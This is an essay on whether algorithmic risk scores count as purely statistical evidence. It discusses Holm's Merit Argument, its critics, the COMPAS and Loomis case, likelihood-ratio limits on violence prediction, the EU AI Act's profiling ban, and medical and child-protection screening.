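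If a court infers guilt directly from the DNA match, even odds as long as two trillion to one look like bare statistics, because a chance match would be astonishing but would need no special explanation. Schmidt and colleagues think the court should ask what best explains the match. If Chubbs left the DNA, one chain of events accounts for both the sample at the scene and the profile in the database, whereas if somebody else left it, there are two unconnected chains and an enormous coincidence. The first explanation is simpler and fits better with what the court knows about how rare such matches are. They argue that evidence always normically supports its best explanation, so the match is individualised evidence against Chubbs.

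They limit the argument to extreme probabilities. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the DNA came from someone else, they would not count the match as individualised. This looks awkward, because the rival explanation still involves two separate chains and only the probability has changed. Their account still differs from a threshold view with a very high threshold, because it separates Hank from Chubbs even when the two are about equally likely to be guilty. Suppose the yard held two trillion prisoners and all but one attacked. Hank would then be about as likely to be guilty as Chubbs, but his guilt would not be the best explanation of the headcount, since the others could have produced the same total without him.

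The same reasoning applies to retinal screening. If Harry's photographs had shown extensive bleeding typical of retinopathy, the disease would probably have been the best explanation, and a positive result could have counted as individualised evidence. His actual score of 2 out of 10 could not count as individualised evidence. The same program can apparently produce both individualised and purely statistical evidence, which is a problem for Holm's claim that the way classification works makes algorithmic evidence purely statistical.

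### The judge generalises too

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, rejects the idea that statistical evidence is inherently unsuited to decisions about individuals. He compares two bail hearings that both end in detention. In one, the judge defers to a tool that weighs the arrestee's age, sex and alleged offence. In the other, the judge considers the same facts along with the arrestee's demeanour, criminal record, lack of steady work and substance abuse. The second judge also relies on generalisations about how unemployed people or people with addictions tend to behave. Chiao thinks the most obvious difference is that researchers have tested the tool's generalisations against data, whereas the judge's come from one person's experience.

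Holm could agree that the second judge's evidence is also purely statistical. His objection would then apply to anyone who predicts behaviour from a list of characteristics, so replacing the algorithm with a human would not answer it.

Chiao also points out that at a bail hearing the prosecution has to show an elevated risk that the accused will flee or commit a crime, not that he will. This suggests a way around the Merit Argument. If a bank decides that applicants merit loans by being low-risk, a reliable score may justify the belief that an applicant is low-risk. Holm's story of the broken computer doesn't rule this out, because the bank in it had already chosen having a job, not probably having one, as its criterion.

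Chiao disagrees with Enoch, Spectre and Fisher about what it means for evidence to track the truth. They ask what the court would have believed had this defendant been innocent. He proposes measuring how well a rule separates the guilty from the innocent over many cases, which he calls diagnosticity. He borrows two measures from medical testing. Sensitivity, in this medical sense, is the share of guilty people whom the rule convicts, and specificity is the share of innocent people whom it acquits. A court that convicts everyone in the yard has a sensitivity of 99/99, or 1, and a specificity of 0/1, or 0. Chiao suggests that the case seems troubling because of this zero specificity, since the court apparently makes no effort to find the innocent prisoner.

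He then supposes that the court also initially suspects the 9,900 other people in town. The rule "convict whoever was in the yard" clears all of them and wrongly convicts only the one innocent prisoner, so its specificity is 9,900/9,901, or about 0.9999 (Chiao prints 0.99). He concedes that a rule doesn't become acceptable by clearing people whom nobody seriously suspected. In Holm's story only the prisoners are under suspicion, so the specificity is still zero.

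Most algorithms do much better than the rule in the prison yard, which treats everyone alike. Retinal software that finds 270 of 300 cases and clears most healthy patients distinguishes between people. It resembles the yard rule only in how it treats patients with the same score. Harry and 99 others score 2 out of 10, and the software treats all 100 alike, although 20 of them are ill.

Chiao's main conclusion is what he calls the Anodyne Thought: there is always a reason to want accurate verdicts, and other values can outweigh it but never cancel it. This is compatible with Holm's final position, because a county can have both a reason to use the more accurate algorithm and a pro tanto reason to want individualised evidence, and then has to weigh them. But Chiao gives grounds for doubting that the second reason exists. He argues that an innocent person who spends years in prison is no less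 wronged when the mistake came from an eyewitness than when it came from reliable statistics, and he asks whether the compensation should differ.

He takes more seriously the argument that the rule of law requires courts to check whether the state may use its power against this particular person. He replies that the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, which they can do only by comparing a limited number of features. Insisting on individual proof can also leave injustice uncorrected. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man facing execution in Georgia presented statistics indicating that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black victims. The Supreme Court rejected his claim five to four because he had not shown that any official had discriminated against him.

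### One applicant, two scores

Chiao also discusses the case of Shonubi, a drug courier. To estimate how much heroin he had smuggled, a court used the average for Nigerian couriers who flew through JFK airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, so the court could instead have used the average for toll collectors who smuggle heroin. This is the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and we can't tell from the frequencies alone which one gives the probability for that person.

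Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.8, and Maria, a 24-year-old nurse, applies. In the bank's records, 700 of 1,000 borrowers aged 24 repaid, as did 950 of 1,000 nurses. Maria is turned down if the bank uses a model based on age, which gives her 0.70, but gets the loan if it uses one based on occupation, which gives her 0.95. Both models can be calibrated. The bank could look at 24-year-old nurses instead, but it may have records of only three, and if it keeps adding details, Maria will eventually be alone in her group.

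The yard hides this problem because Hank has only one recorded feature. With a real score, someone has to decide which similarities count.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that we can't use calibration to make that decision. Many writers on fairness hold that if scores are calibrated within racial groups, a given score "means the same thing" for members of each group. Hu imagines Emily, a white woman of 20 with a score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80 per cent of white people and 80 per cent of 20-year-olds, but in 67.5 per cent of women and 70 per cent of white women aged 20. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and those facts don't establish what an 8 means for Emily. Calibration within every possible group would require perfect prediction, since for any imperfect algorithm we can define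 a group containing only the people it gets wrong.

Hu's argument suggests that a score may not even justify a particular degree of confidence about an individual. This seems to help Holm, but the argument applies to witnesses as well. A witness who is right 95 per cent of the time overall may be right much less often at night or about strangers. Chiao quotes the legal scholar Mike Redmayne to make a similar point, that if belonging to several reference classes blocked inference, nobody could infer anything.

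Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, accept that data can't settle the problem for a single person. They illustrate it with a version of the rodeo, adapted from Bolinger, in which only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts present paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout, so the probability that he did not pay is 0.99, 0.1 or about 0.33, depending on the group. (In fact the figures show that he paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so someone who paid was both.)

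Their main claim is that the problem becomes less serious when an institution makes many predictions. Suppose two models differ by more than some small amount ε about at least a fraction ε of the population. The people they disagree about fall into two groups, those the first model scores higher and those the second scores higher. One of these groups must contain at least ε/2 of the population. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than ε, so the actual frequency of the outcome in the group must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them. The institution can measure that frequency and correct the model that is wrong.

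In Maria's case, the bank could check everyone whom the occupation model scores much higher than the age model does, perhaps thousands of young people in steady jobs, so it wouldn't need records of many 24-year-old nurses. If 80 per cent of them repaid, but the age model had predicted 70 per cent on average and the occupation model 95 per cent, both models would need correcting. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 records would typically be enough to bring two reasonably good models within 0.05 of each other for 95 per cent of people.

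This is a good answer to the worry that a bank's choice between two equally well-supported models is arbitrary. It gives Maria less assurance, since she may be among the remaining 5 per cent. Agreement between models also doesn't make their evidence individualised. Two models that gave every prisoner in the yard a score of 0.99 would agree completely and be perfectly calibrated for the yard as a whole, but neither would help a court tell Hank from the man who held back.

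## What follows for risk scores in criminal justice, medicine and child protection?

The best-known ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that assesses offenders using their criminal files and an interview. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

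The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The judge still cited the scores when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. The sentence was six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS violated his right to an individualised sentence. He also objected that the program's secrecy kept him from checking its accuracy, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that COMPAS compares an offender with a group of similar people and "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will reoffend". It upheld the sentence anyway, because the score had not been decisive. The trial judge had other reasons for refusing probation and said the sentence would have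 been the same without the score. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, the court also said that a score cannot justify a longer or shorter sentence, and told officials to attach disclaimers to future scores, for example that nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin.

The court therefore described COMPAS much as Holm describes algorithms in general. But his argument doesn't show that the ruling was wrong, because he objects only to decisions based solely on an algorithm's output.

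Schmidt and colleagues doubt that other evidence is a sufficient safeguard. A judge who sees a prognosis from an apparently objective program may be unable to give the other evidence its due weight, and can't look inside the program to check how well it fits the person. If that happened often, judges could formally consider several kinds of evidence but in practice base the sentence on the score, and Holm's argument would apply after all.

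Research on judges has so far found little support for this worry. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence, most of it American, and find no sign of over-reliance. The first randomised field trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, in 1,891 cases. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without them. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over the years.

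But a judge who ignores a score may not be weighing it well. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. So whether other evidence gets proper weight seems to depend a good deal on the judge.

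### Sentencing on a forecast

Schmidt and colleagues also argue that the objection to bare statistics applies to sentences as well as verdicts. They think this is straightforward in German law, where verdict and sentence belong to a single proceeding with one standard of proof. Common law has looser evidence requirements at sentencing, so there they appeal to justice. They argue that for someone facing six years in prison, it makes little difference whether the group statistics were used to reach the verdict or the sentence. They conclude that a harsher sentence requires evidence that this person will reoffend, not just that similar people do. COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information, but they don't think a longer list helps, since a person with every item on it may still be unlikely to reoffend.

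An obvious objection is that a forecast differs from a finding of past fact. A court has to find that Hank attacked the guard before convicting him, but it can sentence Loomis without finding that he will commit another crime. Schmidt and colleagues themselves say that the court has to ask how likely he is to reoffend, and a calibrated score seems to give exactly that probability. They reply that evidence about the future can be individualised too, as when a mother describes her son's decline. This shows that courts could ask for such evidence, but not that they must. They also accept that an individualised prognosis may still be unreliable.

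Their argument about incentives is an objection to how the law treats people. It does not depend on what a court has to believe, so it would stand even if the score answered the court's question well. The prospect of a lighter sentence can encourage convicts to change, but only if changing would affect their prognosis. Someone who will count as high-risk whatever they do may reasonably conclude there is no point in trying.

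Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, builds a theory on complaints of this kind. She argues that the right to be "treated as an individual" is a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, so the state may not impose extra burdens on some people because other people have done wrong. It can't be a right to personalised treatment, she reasons, because an algorithm with enough data can tailor a sentence more closely than any judge. Nor can it be only a right to be presumed law-abiding, because conviction ends that presumption, and using statistics at sentencing would then need no further defence.

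This allows the state to use predictive tools if people can know which facts about them count and can control those facts by their own choices. Where people can't avoid a burden, the state must distribute it fairly or ensure that they get benefits that outweigh it. Jorgensen thinks these conditions rule out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street crime, although they might permit some uses against white-collar crime. COMPAS does badly by this standard because its developer keeps the method secret and people can't choose their sex or change their age at first arrest.

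Her account applies to Loomis more directly than Holm's does, because a burden can be unfair even if the score was only one of several reasons for it. It also doesn't depend on statistical evidence being defective. But it barely applies to a diabetic whom a clinic tells to come back in a year, since that patient isn't bearing a burden for anyone else's wrongdoing.

Jorgensen mentions a weakness in statistical evidence when she discusses respect. She holds that before the state harms someone on purpose, its confidence that this is right should be high and resilient, meaning that few new facts could bring it below the required level. The 0.99 probability that Hank is guilty is not resilient, because one clear photograph of him standing aside would reduce it to almost nothing. But the same photograph would discredit an eyewitness who had accused him, so resilience may not separate the two kinds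 of evidence as clearly as she needs.

### Far below 99 per cent

Hank's case is puzzling because his guilt is so probable. The scores that courts actually see are much weaker evidence, especially about violence. Two quantities determine how often a "high risk" label is right. The base rate is how common the outcome is among everyone assessed. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the tool flags people who will go on to have the outcome than people who won't. They combine as follows:

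Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

If 5 per cent of defendants would be arrested for a violent felony after release, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17 per cent. A tool would need a likelihood ratio of 1,881 to reach Hank's 99 per cent from the same base rate.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses this formula to calculate how good a tool would have to be for its violence flags to be right even half the time. He puts the rate of violent rearrest before trial at 2 to 5 per cent in most American jurisdictions and the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6.

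| Base rate | Chance that a flag is right, at a ratio of 4 | Ratio needed for a 50 per cent chance | People detained per offence prevented, at a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 19 | 6 |
| 3% | 11% | 32 | 9 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 | 13 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 | 25 |

The last column assumes that detaining someone prevents the offence they would have committed. As an illustration, Pollanen calculated the ratio for COMPAS from the records of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS flagged 39.6 per cent of those who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2 per cent of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. Its flags were right 47 per cent of the time, but the figure was that high only because the study counted violence more broadly, which gave a base rate of 17.3 per cent. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't make the tool better at separating people who reoffend violently from those who don't, because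 it changes people's scores but not their order.

Uneven policing can make the flags less accurate for some groups. Pollanen imagines two groups with the same 3 per cent rate of violence and a tool that counts ten risk markers, such as past arrests. A person who won't be violent has a 15 per cent chance of having any given marker in the less policed group and a 35 per cent chance in the more policed group. The tool's flags are then right 64 per cent of the time in the less policed group and 11 per cent of the time in the more policed one.

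All these figures come from people whom judges released, so the true base rate is higher if judges detain the most dangerous defendants. Pollanen replies that even doubling it from 3 to 6 per cent would only reduce the required ratio from 32 to about 16. The figures are also averages over everyone flagged, so a person with the highest score may be more dangerous than these averages indicate. The problem is specific to rare outcomes. For rearrest of any kind, with a base rate of perhaps 25 per cent, a ratio of 4 gives a probability of 57 per cent.

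Other research suggests that the tools predict only moderately well. A common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. They point out that most validation studies count rearrests or new convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend partly on how much policing an area gets. *Evaluating the evidence in algorithmic evidence-based decision-making* (2021) compares the pretrial tools that American states have adopted statewide. It finds that developers have considerable discretion in how they build, evaluate and document the tools, and that the tools vary in all three respects.

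If a defendant's estimated risk of violence is 17 per cent, the threshold view and its rivals all imply that a judge may not believe the defendant will be violent, so the debate about statistical evidence hardly matters to that question. The judge could still detain the defendant as a precaution, by comparing the expected harms of detention and release. On that rule, detention is justified only if a violent offence is at least 4.75 times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. Whether it is that much worse is a hard question, but the answer doesn't depend on what kind of evidence the judge has.

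### What a 9 means

Holm assumes that nine in ten people who score 9 have the property in question. But Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, explains in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that the program's scores are deciles, or ranks in tenths, within a comparison group of offenders. A 9 means that about 80 per cent of the group look less risky and 10 per cent look riskier. You can't tell from this rank how many people who score 9 reoffend.

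The difference can be large. Suppose that 50 people in a comparison group of 1,000 will commit a violent offence. The top tenth contains 100 people, so even if a perfect ranking placed all 50 there, a score of 10 would mean a 50 per cent chance of violence. With a realistic ranking, the chance would be much lower. The guide also says that each agency chooses its own comparison group, so the same person could score 6 in one place and 8 in another. At a later hearing, Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, complained that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

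Holm's account can apply to risk scores that are ranks if someone supplies the reoffending rate for each score. Without those rates, a judge who sees a score of 9 doesn't have the kind of probability given in the prison yard case.

### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use of an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their behaviour or finances. The ban exempts systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

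In the Act, "solely" describes what the prediction is based on, whereas in Holm's argument it describes what the decision is based on, so the exception differs from a demand for individualised evidence, although it sounds much like one. If a police force predicts crimes from people's addresses and debts, and an officer considers each prediction alongside other information before acting, Holm's argument doesn't apply to the officer's decision, but the prediction may still be illegal. Holm's argument does apply to a bank that automatically refuses loans on the basis of a score, but this ban doesn't. The ban also allows no trade-off against accuracy or efficiency, whereas Holm thinks other values can outweigh the lack of individualised evidence.

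It is less clear how the ban would apply to a program like COMPAS. A criminal record consists of verifiable facts, so a forecast that uses one may not rest solely on profiling. But those facts concern earlier crimes, and the exception covers working out who took part in a crime. That task fits an investigation better than a sentencing hearing.

### Referring patients

Holm seems at first to have seen the argument as a serious threat to medical software. In *Data-driven decisions about individual patients* (2023), he argues that some AI devices rely on purely statistical evidence. If he is right, he says, medicine may need "a radical rethinking" of such devices and of statistical evidence in general. In the *Synthese* article, he resists the most drastic consequence, a ban on automatic screening for diabetic eye disease.

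His reluctance is understandable in the circumstances he describes. The country has too few eye specialists to examine every diabetic, and the software is as accurate as human experts. Suppose again that the software finds 270 of the 300 patients in every 1,000 who have the disease, and that it flags 350 people in all, as many as the specialists can see. A clinic that chose 350 patients at random would expect to reach only 105 of the 300. The other 30 patients whom the software misses have to wait a year for their next screening, and some could lose their sight as a result. Those who deploy the software have to defend that harm openly, and here they could point to the 165 more patients who get help than under random selection. Their case would be much weaker if there were enough specialists to examine everyone.

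Holm has also written about what makes automatic referrals legitimate, meaning that patients should accept them even when they are mistaken. He argues that legitimacy depends on results, specifically accuracy and a fair distribution of errors. In one of his examples, software makes ten mistakes in 100 decisions, five about the 80 patients from a majority group and five about the 20 from a minority. The risk of a mistake is therefore about 6 per cent for majority patients and 25 per cent for minority patients, who could reasonably say that the software doesn't work for them.

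A clinic might use a different cut-off for each group to even out the errors. It could then refer Paula but not Paul, although both have the same score. If Paul complains, Holm thinks the best reply is that the clinic is distributing scarce appointments across a population, so the decision isn't really about him. This differs from a doctor's choice of treatment for one patient.

This is hard to reconcile with the Merit Argument, which rests on the premise that a person can object to evidence that is only about a group. If a referral isn't really about Paul, he has no obvious claim to individualised evidence either, and the use of group evidence no longer seems to be even an objection that efficiency has to outweigh. Holm could respond by limiting the Merit Argument to decisions that pass judgement on a person. That would fit the comparison with blame, and the argument would then cover sentencing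 but not eye screening. But he would have to give up his claim that allocating resources is, in general, like blaming.

### Answering the calls

Holm's example is based on a real child-protection system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) describe in a case study. There, the staff who receive and screen the calls make the decision. They hear things that public records don't contain, and this can change what a score means for a particular child.

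In Holm's automated county, Hannah's score of 3 out of 10 was too low for a visit. If a neighbour says she has seen burns on Hannah's arm, that is testimony about Hannah. Suppose that, among children with the same score, callers make reports like this four times as often about those who suffer mistreatment as about those who don't. The odds of mistreatment then rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63 per cent. The score is useful here as a starting point, and Holm's argument gives no reason to object to using it that way.

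A low score could also do harm by leading staff to dismiss a credible caller. The studies of judges offer only limited reassurance, since people who answer calls all day work under different pressures. A county could guard against such dismissals by using high scores to add visits but never using low scores to cancel visits that the call justifies. No child with a credible report would then lose a visit because of what usually happens to children with similar records, although the county would need more caseworkers.
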